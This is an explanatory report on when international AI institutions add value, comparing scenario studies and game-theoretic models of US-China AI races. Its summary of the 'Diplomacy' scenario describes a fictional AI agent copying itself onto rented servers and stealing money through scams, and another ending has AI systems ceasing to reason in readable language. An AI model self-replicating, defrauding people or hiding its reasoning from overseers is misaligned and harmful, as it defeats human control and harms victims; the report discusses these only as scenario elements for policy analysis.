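# How AI development scenarios affect the value of international cooperation institutions

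## What do international AI institutions do, and when is one worth having?

International AI institutions are lasting arrangements that states use to deal with AI together. A hotline between two capitals counts, and so would a treaty organisation with its own inspectors. Few exist so far. In the summer of 2026, the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI governance, with 193 states, and its new scientific panel published its first report (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Proposals are much more common. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 of them.

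Whether any of these bodies is worth building depends on how AI and world politics develop. In a competitive future, states would compete over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at the time, and share little. In a cooperative future, they would accept common rules or work jointly, though their interests would still differ. Researchers test plans against such futures by writing scenarios, which are internally consistent accounts of how events might go, not forecasts. An institution that matters a great deal in one scenario may be useless or impossible to establish in another.

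### Why states might need each other

Much of the later debate builds on *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. The paper starts from the concern that harm from AI can cross borders. Someone in one country can use a model from a second to attack a third with a chemical agent or malicious code, and an accident in a widely used system can spread across borders. National regulation may therefore fail to protect even the state that adopts it. Falling costs make this worse. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the computing power (compute) needed to train a model of fixed performance falls about tenfold every two years, so a dangerous capability that only a few firms can afford comes within reach of many.

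Rivalry between countries adds pressure to develop AI quickly. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) applies game theory to the race between the United States and China to build AGI, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Each government fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive advantage, so each may rush even if both would be safer at a slower pace. Opponents of regulation were already citing national competitiveness in 2023.

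Incompatible rules are a milder problem than a race. Developers may decline to export to a country whose rules are costly to follow or leave their secrets exposed, and Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (2026) describes AI governance as growing fast and becoming more fragmented. But once governments agree on a common standard, most of them gain by sticking to it, whereas a state that cheats in a race while the others hold back may gain a lot. A forum may therefore be enough to align rules, but restraint in a race also requires some way to check that states are complying.

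International institutions can also widen access to AI. Few societies can afford to build frontier AI, and private firms may neglect the languages of the rest or charge more than they can pay. Dependence on foreign suppliers also carries a political risk. In June 2026, US government action made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days, although nothing had gone wrong technically or commercially (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

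None of this guarantees agreement. Governments and companies still disagree about what the risks are, which safeguards are needed and who should set them, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

### Seven functions

Asking which functions need performing, whatever body performs them, is more useful than asking, as much of the literature does, whether AI needs its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Seven functions cover most of what Ho and colleagues and Maas and Villalobos describe: research, standard-setting, monitoring, verification, crisis communication, enforcement and the sharing of benefits.

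Ho and colleagues break the work into eight finer tasks and group them into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced systems and spread access to them. An AI Safety Project would pool researchers and compute for technical safety work. Maas and Villalobos sort the proposals they found into seven models. The table matches both schemes to the seven functions, but the match is loose in places because the schemes were designed for other purposes.

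| Function | Model in Ho and colleagues | Model in Maas and Villalobos | Precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, including shared assessment | AI Safety Project; Commission on Frontier AI | International joint research; scientific consensus-building | CERN (particle physics); Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Standard-setting | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Political consensus-building and norm-setting; coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization |
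| Monitoring | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Enforcement of standards or restrictions (registers and tracking) | Trade database of the endangered-species convention |
| Verification | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Enforcement of standards or restrictions (inspection) | IAEA; Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |
| Crisis communication | None | Stabilization and emergency response | 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents |
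| Enforcement | Advanced AI Governance Organization, in part | Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Nuclear Suppliers Group (export controls) |
| Sharing of benefits | Frontier AI Collaborative | Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi (vaccines); IAEA nuclear fuel bank |

**Research** covers joint work on making AI safe and joint assessment of what AI can do. A safety project modelled on CERN would need access to the best models, which firms guard closely because a visitor with enough access could copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). The project might also pull safety researchers away from the laboratories that build the risky systems. Joint assessment of AI has less earlier work to build on than climate assessment did. Almost two decades of multilateral assessments preceded the climate panel's founding, and a recent report by the panel drew on 234 scientists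 from 66 states and some 14,000 papers. AI had nothing comparable in 2023, so the UN's scientific panel on AI, which first met in March 2026, has to work without that base. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that the UN panel can give governments a common body of evidence only if it balances scientific independence against political legitimacy.

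**Standard-setting** spares each regulator from writing its own safety rules and puts some pressure on laggards. It can work without universal membership. Many states outside the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, follow its standards because they see an advantage in doing so. The review by Maas and Villalobos finds that technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones, a difference that matters for competitive futures. The chief weakness of standard-setting is that international standards take a long time to write, and a frontier model from a year ago may now be both outdated and widespread.

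**Monitoring** means collecting information about AI activity, whether or not a rule applies to it. **Verification**, which people often confuse with monitoring, means checking whether a party is keeping a specific commitment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verification as a set of processes or tools that give one party more confidence in the other's compliance, typically by detecting violations. Some methods are more intrusive than others. In the least intrusive, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In a more intrusive method, an outside body reviews whether a country has adopted the right regulations and applies them, which is roughly how the aviation and money-laundering bodies work. In the most intrusive, inspectors would look for large data centres and go inside. Ho and colleagues expect agreement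 to become harder as methods become more intrusive, partly because states fear that inspectors will pass secrets to a rival.

**Crisis communication** is meant to warn other states of a dangerous event, establish that everyone knows about it and keep an accident from looking like an attack. Ho and colleagues don't include it in their four models. Maas and Villalobos list it under stabilization and emergency response, but found few proposals. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) urges developers and governments to improve international coordination before such an emergency. A warning may arrive after a dangerous system is already loose, when countermeasures may be too slow. Even so, states give up very little by setting up an incident channel, which matters a lot when trust is low.

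**Enforcement** means penalizing those who break the rules. In aviation, states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without the required certification, and they could likewise refuse AI imports from uncertified jurisdictions. The toughest proposal in the review by Maas and Villalobos would let the UN Security Council back an AI agency with force. China and the United States both hold vetoes on the Council, so that threat could bind only other states. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that states have come to regard verification under nuclear and chemical weapons agreements as indispensable, but that enforcing those agreements remains hard when geopolitical tension rises.

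**Sharing of benefits** can be an end in itself, as when Gavi negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poor countries. It can also give states a reason to join an institution, if access to advanced AI is reserved for those that accept safety rules. In both cases, a system powerful enough to be worth sharing may also be open to serious misuse, and access alone does little for a country without the data centres, training and local firms to use it.

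Ho and colleagues also judged which tasks serve which purposes. For harmonising regulation, they gave a plain yes only to setting standards and helping states apply them. For managing geopolitical pressure, they gave a plain yes only to monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips, and a "maybe" to developing AI jointly and spreading access. If they are right, the functions that most directly affect a race are among those that require the most of rivals. These are expert judgements that nobody has measured. Their "no" to consensus-building for managing this pressure looks too firm, since a government persuaded that haste endangers its own citizens has less reason to hurry, whatever its rival does.

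One body can perform several functions. The IAEA writes safeguards standards, inspects, and promotes research and access, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency with the same three tasks. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) prefer a network of overlapping bodies because they think only a network can keep up with the technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds many scholars doubtful about copying any single institution. The disagreement is about how to divide the functions among bodies, and it matters less than it first seems. If rivals refuse to join a central agency, though, none of its functions are performed, while a network that loses its inspections can still run a hotline.

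### Added value

Showing that a function is useful does not show that an institution is worth having. The relevant quantity is added value: how much better the outcome is with the institution than without it, in the same scenario. Comparing a cooperative future that has an inspectorate with a competitive future that lacks one would credit the inspectorate with the whole difference in politics. Since an institution may never come into being, or may fail, the gain also needs weighting:

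expected added value = *p* × (*W* − *N*)

Here *W* is the outcome with a working institution, *N* the outcome without it, and *p* the chance that states build it and that it works in that scenario.

People who disagree about institutions often disagree about *N*. Without a new body, there would still be laws, export controls and existing organisations, and Maas and Villalobos note that states can extend any of these to AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States holds its lead through strong export controls on AI chips and very strong security around model weights. Someone who expects that lead to last and trusts the United States to use it carefully will set *N* high and see little for an institution to add, while someone who expects the lead to shrink, or fears what the leading country might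 build in a hurry, will set it low.

The chance *p* depends on whether states create an institution and whether it becomes effective in time. The nuclear record shows that these steps can be decades apart. The IAEA was founded in 1957 and had its first safeguards document in 1961, but it took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and it gained stronger verification powers in 1997. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) relays a warning that comparable AI institutions may also need years or decades, while AI capabilities grow much faster. An agency that develops this slowly adds nothing in a scenario where the decisive years come first. There is also little evidence on whether a given design would work. Maas and Villalobos found most proposals vague and left their effectiveness to later research.

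An institution can have a lower expected value in a future where it is needed more, because it is less likely to be created there. Suppose, using invented numbers, that outcomes are scored from 0 to 100 and the institution is an inspectorate for data centres. In a competitive future, a working inspectorate would raise the score from 20 to 70, a gain of 50, but rivals have only a 4 per cent chance of creating one, so the expected gain is 2 points. In a cooperative future, it would raise the score from 70 to 85, a gain of only 15, but the chance of creating one is 60 per cent, so the expected gain is 9 points.

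The chance can also change within a scenario. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too serious to ignore. If so, an institution would become feasible only after some of the harm it was meant to prevent had already happened. That is a reason to design institutions in advance, even ones that no government would accept today.

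Added value can also be negative. A collaborative that spreads dangerous capabilities leaves the world worse off than no collaborative, and a failed negotiation can use up goodwill that a smaller agreement needed. The simple formula leaves out this loss of goodwill because it assumes that a failed attempt does no harm.

Nobody knows which scenario will happen, so a high score in only one is a weak reason to choose an institution. An institution is robust if it performs acceptably across many scenarios, even if it is the best choice in none. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply the same idea to national policy when they urge the United States to prioritise measures that avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes. Suppose a successful hotline would add 10 points in the competitive future, where it has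 a 50 per cent chance of success, and 4 points in the cooperative one, where it has a 90 per cent chance. Its expected added value is 5 points in the first and 3.6 in the second. If a planner requires at least 3 points in each future, the hotline is robust and the inspectorate is not, though a planner who was sure of cooperation would still choose the inspectorate.

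## Which futures for advanced AI do scenario studies describe?

Testing whether an institution is robust requires a set of possible futures. Four organisations published such sets in 2025 and 2026: RAND, an American research organisation; the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI; and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank.

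### Four sets of futures

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) arranges its scenarios in a grid, based on whether one actor leads the development of AGI or several race closely, and on who ends up with more power.

| | United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
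| **Several actors race** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In "Cold War 2", the United States and China reach rough parity, try to deny each other chips and research, and leave themselves little room to coordinate on safety. In "The New '90s", American companies working closely with their government get more than a year ahead of everyone else, and the government decides who may use the technology. "The Corked Bottle" begins with an accident, such as an AI malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. A treaty then restricts AGI development and lets international monitors check data centres. Both powers sign it but quietly continue developing AGI at a slower pace. Other futures include "The Wild Frontier", in which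 AGI becomes so cheap that no government can contain it, and "Mushroom Cloud Computing", in which China fears falling behind for good and takes steps that could lead to war.

Pavel and colleagues drafted futures from the existing literature, tested them with 26 interviewees and revised them. They chose futures for their consequences rather than their likelihood.

CFG's *The future of AI* (2025) presents five stories with dated events and two endings each. In "Plateau", AI hits technical limits. In "Big AI", a few American companies dominate. In "Diplomacy", an accident pushes governments to cooperate. In "Arms race", the United States and China treat AI as a military asset. In "Take-off", AI improves itself faster than people can follow.

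CFG built them by listing 25 factors that might shape AI's course and keeping nine, each either true or false. One was whether AI could speed up AI research at least threefold. Another was whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, had a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models. From the 512 possible combinations, CFG removed those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It merged the rest into about ten stories and reworked them with help from 20 outside experts.

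MIRI's set starts from what governments do. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four trajectories:

- **Light-Touch:** private companies continue to develop AI and governments intervene little.
- **US National Project:** Washington races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** progress stays slow because each state threatens to disrupt its rivals' projects.
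- **Off Switch and Halt:** states build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them.

Barnett and Scher also rate each trajectory for four dangers. They give the halt a low risk of war, misuse and loss of control over AI, and a medium risk of locking in bad political conditions. They rate the national project as high risk for everything except misuse, and the threat of sabotage as low risk for misuse and high risk for war. These ratings are their own judgement, and they say they favour the halt. They also expect one trajectory to lead into another. For example, a threat of sabotage might give way to a verified agreement.

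CIGI's scenarios came out of a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, which it ran with Canada's Privy Council Office for about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. In *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control over AI and three possible numbers of leading developers, then picked five of the 30 resulting combinations. In "AI Stall", progress stops but AI spreads. In "Precarious Precipice", AI falls just short of AGI and could leap ahead at any moment. The other three involve superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything. In "Hypercompetition", two or more actors each control a superintelligence; in "Hyperpower", a single actor controls one; and in "Rogue ASI", nobody does. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that people could control a superintelligence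 at all, but they included the controllable versions because some companies and policymakers are aiming for them.

The role of cooperation in each set of scenarios matters for judging institutions. CIGI's three variables all concern AI and its developers, so cooperation appears only as advice on surviving each future. CFG includes an international agreement among its nine starting factors. MIRI's trajectories come closest to a list of institutional choices, but MIRI explains less about what would lead a government to choose one over another.

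### Institutions in the "Diplomacy" story

CFG's "Diplomacy" describes its institutions in the most detail. In September 2026, a summit on AI security sets up the first of them, a modest working group on ways to verify future treaties. China has no formal invitation, but many of its leading researchers attend.

In one scenario, set in late 2027, an AI agent called Nova, made by a fictional American company, copies itself onto rented servers and steals about $140,000 through scams before the company and US Cyber Command shut it down. The public is alarmed, and the American and Chinese presidents set up a hotline. Participants at a new summit in Washington agree to pool money for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Plans for a UN agency modelled on the IAEA stay vague because some countries want a new body and others want to expand the existing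 one.

The test comes in February 2029, when another American company announces that it can no longer make its newest model safe to release. Its filters catch 95 per cent of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help, but a single success could let terrorists build a biological weapon. The company asks both governments to ban such models, even for internal use.

The presidents talk over the hotline and agree on much less. Neither will stop internal development, because each fears that the other would continue in secret. Both bar their companies from releasing more capable models to the public, promise better security at data centres, and ban open models that took more than 10²⁷ operations to train. They restrict releases because anyone can see a public release, but not a training run inside a guarded building.

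In one ending, "Licensed utopia", researchers first make models much harder to trick and then learn to detect when a model is being deceptive. Governments negotiate a treaty only after researchers have largely solved the technical problem, and the United States, China, the EU and dozens of other countries sign it in 2031. Companies need a licence for advanced systems and must accept audits and on-site inspections. They may develop models up to a capability threshold, which member states review every year and can raise by a supermajority. Licensed companies also pay a 25 per cent AI tax, and members share the revenue according to population and development needs. The IAEA enforces the rules because there is too little time to build a new agency.

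In the other ending, "Unstable pause", alignment research falls behind. AI systems stop reasoning in readable language, which makes them harder to inspect. The release ban makes this worse because university laboratories and foreign safety institutes can't study unreleased models. Diplomats discuss chips that would report on how their owners use them. These might make it possible to verify a full halt, but governments worry that someone could remove the safeguards or secretly make chips without them. Military work continues throughout. In 2031, Washington lets a company run a limited fleet of AI researchers on secure government computers for a year. Beijing does the same within days, and generals on both sides try to make as much progress as they can before the year ends.

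In the second ending, the release ban eroded even though states could verify it, because it did not cover the more important competition. Nobody could have verified a ban on that competition. Both endings begin with the same hotline and the same release ban, and they diverge mostly because of scientific luck. In "Licensed utopia", the treaty spreads safety that has already been achieved. The two endings are therefore weak evidence that a licensing treaty makes AI safe.

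### Institutions in the "Arms race" story

In "Arms race", the United States starts a secret national AI project in 2026, and China merges its AI companies into a state consortium. China then steals American model weights, and by early 2028 each side is attacking the power supply of the other's data centres. In July 2028, the Chinese president publicly proposes a pause on military AI and links it to Taiwan. Washington refuses, arguing that no agreement means anything without reliable verification.

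In the "Hot war" ending, Chinese troops land on Taiwan a month later. Both militaries have automated much of their command, so they launch retaliatory strikes within seconds. China hits American data centres, and the United States warns that it will treat any further attack on them as a nuclear first strike. The scenario includes no incident channel. A hotline might have helped in the month before the landing, but once automated systems were exchanging fire within seconds, a call between presidents would probably have come too late.

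In "Multipolar world", China blockades the island instead. The United States issues an ultimatum, China makes a nuclear threat, and the two then reach a bargain. Both sides pause some military AI programmes. China lifts tariffs and guarantees supplies of critical minerals, and the United States gives up further restrictions on AI hardware. At first, neither side can check whether the other is complying. The EU and several neutral countries then station auditors at major data centres and chip factories, supported by satellite images and tamper-evident cameras. The two powers give the monitors more authority after each new crisis. A major drawback is that governments also end up restricting ordinary commercial use of AI, because it looks so much like secret training.

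In July, Washington rejected a pause because it couldn't verify it, but it later accepted a truce that it couldn't verify either. Inspection technology hadn't improved, but the alternative was now a possible nuclear war, so even an imperfect agreement was worth having. In terms of added value, *N*, the outcome without an institution, had become much worse. Poor verification makes agreement harder, but how good verification has to be depends on what happens if the talks fail.

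### What separates competition from cooperation

Whether governments race to develop advanced AI depends heavily on how large the benefit looks and whether only one side can have it. In CFG's "Plateau", talk of an arms race fades once officials conclude that AI won't give anyone a decisive military edge. In "Arms race", both governments believe that it will. Pavel and colleagues point out that perceptions of AGI's strategic value could drive conflict whatever its actual capabilities. RAND's crisis exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), offer some support, since players who saw an advantage in being first urged a more aggressive response. Whether only one side can have the benefit probably matters more than its size. A cure for cancer would be enormously valuable, but one country's having it wouldn't threaten another, whereas a system that could disable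 a rival's nuclear weapons would.

A wide gap between the rivals can calm the leader but alarm the follower. A close race leaves little time for caution, as in "Cold War 2", and CFG expects a large American lead to ease the pressure. But "Mushroom Cloud Computing" starts with a growing American lead, which convinces China that it must act before the gap becomes permanent. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that near-equality might also help, because two powers with superintelligence could settle into a stable balance if neither could defeat the other without serious harm to itself. However, they see a high risk of war before that point.

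Governments also cooperate more readily when they think they face the same danger. In both "Diplomacy" and "The Corked Bottle", an accident convinces them that they do. Root's (2026) game-theoretic model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* similarly suggests that risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse and misaligned AI, could create conditions for cooperation. Even after Nova's escape, however, the American president's advisers disagree about whether AI or China is the main threat. It is also doubtful that a $140,000 theft would move real governments as far as it does in the story. CFG assumed from the start that a crisis would spark cooperation rather than deriving that reaction.

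Finally, the scenarios differ in whether states can check each other's promises, which affects what they agree to as much as whether they agree. In "Diplomacy", they settle for a rule about releases because releases are easy to see. Even deterrence by sabotage requires states to see what their rivals are doing. Barnett and Scher note that it needs AI projects secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival states to watch and disrupt. Nobody designs security to fall within that narrow range.

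These four conditions vary independently, so most of the sets include futures that are neither competitive nor cooperative throughout.

| Future | What states share or accept | Where they still compete |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Common rules and open markets among allies | The allies deny chips to China and Russia |
| The Corked Bottle | A treaty and monitored data centres | Both powers evade the treaty |
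| "Diplomacy", before it splits | A hotline, pooled safety research and a release ban | Internal and military development |
| "Multipolar world" | A truce and outside auditors | Three blocs, with repeated cyberattacks |
| Threat of Sabotage | A slower pace | Each side stays ready to attack the other's projects |

Planners need to know which activities states will compete in, and with whom, not only whether the future will be competitive or cooperative. States that race to build military AI may still have the same goal for a hotline, and close allies may cooperate largely to exclude a rival.

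### How far to trust the scenarios

The four sets agree on much, including the central role of American and Chinese choices, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The people who produced them know and advise one another. CFG's expert panel included Cass-Beggs, da Mota, a senior RAND staff member and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Pavel and colleagues cite that scenario, as do Barnett and Scher. The four organisations are also all North American or European.

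Pavel and colleagues measure outcomes by whether the United States gains or loses, and they acknowledge that interviewing mostly AI experts may have tilted the scenarios towards technical questions. They merged the case in which America and its rivals both gain at everyone else's expense into other scenarios, although it matters most to countries without frontier AI. They also showed interviewees a hopeful future called "The New Renaissance", in which AGI develops under strict controls and science flourishes, but it isn't among the final eight scenarios. An earlier RAND set included a similar scenario, in which a consortium of governments and companies develops AI together. In the 2025 set, cooperation appears mainly as an alliance against rivals or as a treaty that its signatories break.

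CFG left people with direct ties to industry off its expert panel to keep it independent, which also excluded those who know most about what companies are building. It discarded scenarios in which an arms race starts before AI can speed up AI research, reasoning that governments wouldn't treat AI as a security priority until then. This is a serious gap, because states have raced for weapons that didn't improve themselves, and an early race would leave less time to build institutions. CFG also dropped futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse, because it considered them less useful to policymakers, not because it thought them unlikely. This makes sense for a warning, but it means readers can't use the share of scenarios that end in disaster to estimate how likely disaster is.

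Several assumptions in these studies are already out of date. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) reported a consensus among the experts consulted that China was highly unlikely to catch up with the United States in AI breakthroughs. By April 2025, strong Chinese open models had persuaded CFG that the American lead might narrow. In CFG's "Plateau", progress slows further by late 2026. That hasn't happened; in August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, described steady progress. "Precarious Precipice", set in 2030, has AI agents completing coding tasks that would take an expert several hours or days. AI models reached the lower end of that range years earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a December 2025 evaluation in which a model succeeded about half the time on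 software tasks that take people nearly five hours.

"Light-Touch" is also out of date. Barnett and Scher described it in May 2025 as similar to the world at the time, but it fits poorly with the US government action that took two leading models offline in June 2026. That action does fit their prediction that governments would step in as AI gained strategic importance. In both "Diplomacy" and "The Corked Bottle", an accident sets off cooperation. Governments created the UN's scientific panel on AI without such an accident, although the panel assesses evidence and does not restrain anyone.

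The early arrival of capable agents matters more for institutions than most errors in a scenario's dates. In "Diplomacy", four years pass between Nova's escape and the licensing treaty. If AI advances faster than the story assumes but negotiations take as long as usual, the treaty comes too late, even if every other step happens as described.

Scenario work can still help governments prepare, according to Sarma and colleagues, whose review for RAND compares it to defence planning. Governments prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and they could prepare for AGI in the same way, by picking futures that are plausible, consequential and hard to handle. The researchers are much less confident about prediction. The field has no body of resolved forecasts to check its accuracy against, and people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at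 the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The review is limited because language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers directed and checked, and because it doesn't compare the AI capabilities of different countries. But its caution matches how the scenario teams describe their own work. CFG, for example, considered attaching likelihoods to its scenarios and decided against it.

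Scenario sets therefore can't supply *p*, the chance that an institution comes into being and works, and they don't supply its added value either. Sarma and colleagues observe that a government can learn little from a 20 per cent forecast about whether its own actions would change the odds, and they want forecasters to ask how outcomes differ under different decisions. None of the four sets compares the same future with and without an institution. "Diplomacy" comes closest, but its endings differ in their science as well as their politics.

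Sarma and colleagues also argue, based on planning experience rather than a test, that preparing for harder futures often produces tools that work well in easier ones. This is plausible for verification, since a method that satisfies bitter rivals should satisfy friendlier states. It is less plausible for benefit sharing, because a planner who thought only about "Hot war" would have little reason to design the tax and revenue formula that "Licensed utopia" depends on.

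## When does an AI race leave states a reason to cooperate?

Scenario writers choose whether two governments cooperate or race, while game theorists try to work out which the governments would choose, given how good each outcome is for each of them. Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain their AI development or to race. If both show restraint, each gets 5 points. A state that shows restraint while the other races gets 1 point. What the states need from an institution then depends on the payoff from racing alone and the payoff to each when both race.

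### Three games

| Game | Racing alone gives | Both racing gives each | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | What the states need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7 | 2 | Race | Race | Detection and penalties that cancel the gain from cheating |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 2 | Restrain | Race | Confidence that the other will restrain |
| Chicken | 7 | 0 | Race | Restrain | A way to avoid collision and settle who yields |

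In the **prisoner's dilemma**, racing pays whatever the other state does. It gives 7 instead of 5 against a restrained rival, and 2 instead of 1 against a racing one. Both states therefore race and end up with 2 each, although both would prefer 5. Promises don't help, because a state that fully trusts its rival still gains 2 points by cheating. An institution has to cancel that gain. If inspectors detect cheating with probability *q* and the cheat then loses *F* points, racing alone is worth 7 − *qF*, so restraint is at least as good when

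*q* × *F* ≥ 2

If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must be at least 4 points to offset the 2 points a state gains by cheating. If they catch only a tenth, it must be at least 20. Suppose the only penalty is that the agreement collapses and both states race for one later round, each getting 2 points instead of 5. The cheating state then loses 3 points, so inspectors would have to catch at least two thirds of violations. Enforcement may still fail at that rate, because if the penalty falls only on a state that cheats while the other complies, racing remains the best response to racing. The prisoner's dilemma has then become a stag hunt.

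The **stag hunt** is named after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, while any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Here, racing while the other state restrains gives only 4, less than the 5 from mutual restraint, perhaps because the winner must live with a system it built in a hurry. Each state prefers to restrain if the other does, but doesn't want to be the only one restraining. If a state thinks the other will restrain with probability *b*, restraint is worth 5*b* + (1 − *b*) and racing is worth 4*b* + 2(1 − *b*), so restraint is at least as good when *b* is 0.5 or more. Each state therefore needs assurance, meaning good reason to believe that the other will cooperate if it does. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint under any AI safety pact is rational only if each side is confident enough that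 the other is constrained too.

How confident each state must be that the other will show restraint depends on how bad it is to be the only one to do so. If the payoff for restraining alone were −7 instead of 1, because a rival with AGI could dominate the loser, the threshold would rise from 50 to 90 per cent. A stag hunt with very high stakes can therefore require almost as much checking as a prisoner's dilemma, even though nobody gains by cheating.

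In **chicken**, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If both states race, each gets 0, which is worse than yielding. In each of the two stable outcomes, one state races and gets 7 while the other yields and gets 1. If nothing settles which state yields, the balanced strategy is for each to race two-thirds of the time. Both then race in four cases out of nine, and each averages about 2.3 points. If they tossed a coin to decide who yields and both respected the result, each would average 4. Mutual restraint would give each 5, but either state could still gain 2 by breaking it, so it needs the same policing as in the prisoner's dilemma. Preventing both states from racing is more urgent than securing mutual restraint, and often easier.

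States must also settle which of them yields. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding China back, to get a mutual deal. Compensation is another way to settle who yields. If the state that races gives 3 of its 7 points to the state that yields, both end up with 4, so benefit sharing can be useful even between bitter rivals.

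The political scientist Arthur Stein's 1982 article *Coordination and Collaboration* distinguishes two kinds of problem that institutions help states solve. When states share an interest in an outcome that each would gain by abandoning, as in the prisoner's dilemma, they need collaboration, which means defining cheating and watching for it. When they mainly want to avoid some outcome, such as a collision, they need only coordination. They may argue bitterly over which arrangement to adopt, but once they have settled on one, nobody gains by departing from it. The stag hunt is closer to coordination, since an agreement holds without penalties if each side trusts the other to keep it, but building that trust may take a good deal of monitoring.

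A rivalry can change from a prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken. In CFG's "Arms race" story, the threat of nuclear war made pressing on worse for Washington than giving way, so it accepted a truce that could not be verified, with inspections that would have been too weak in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Which game is the AI race?

Abraham and colleagues derive the payoffs from a few quantities that people can argue about separately. The country that develops AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost *c*, which stands for misuse, loss of control or war. Accelerating against a cautious rival then pays when

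(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by how much better it is to win than to lose. With invented values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* and 0.2 for *x*, the left side is 0.3 × 80, or 24. If the shared cost is 15, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is 30, they are in a stag hunt, in which each has reason to cooperate only if it is at least 80 per cent confident that the other will. The two cases differ only in the size of the danger.

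This makes shared assessment of AI risk more useful. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks, but note that real governments may not. Suppose one government puts the cost at 15 and the other at 30. The first will race whatever its rival does. The second would prefer restraint, but once it expects its rival to race, it does better by racing too. Their disagreement about risk is enough to produce a race.

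An institution can also change *B*. If an agreement to share benefits raised the loser's payoff from 20 to 60, the left side of the condition would fall to 12. A shared cost of 15 would then be enough to move the countries from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, even without inspections. But the promise to share has to be believable, and the winner might be powerful enough to ignore it.

Chicken can't occur in this model because both countries bear the whole cost *c* once either accelerates, so the other saves nothing by holding back. If a second racer added enough danger of its own (more than 24 points in the example), holding back would become the better response. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that further work could change. In practice, it determines whether a government that sees its rival racing should join in.

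In the second model, countries invest over many rounds, any of which might produce AGI, and earn returns from ordinary AI progress while they wait. In the example with a shared cost of 15, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 9 points when AGI arrives. Suppose each country sets its pace and keeps to it. If each round has a 10 per cent chance of producing AGI, mutual restraint is stable as long as a restrained country earns over 1 point more per round in the meantime than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn over 9 points more. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer.

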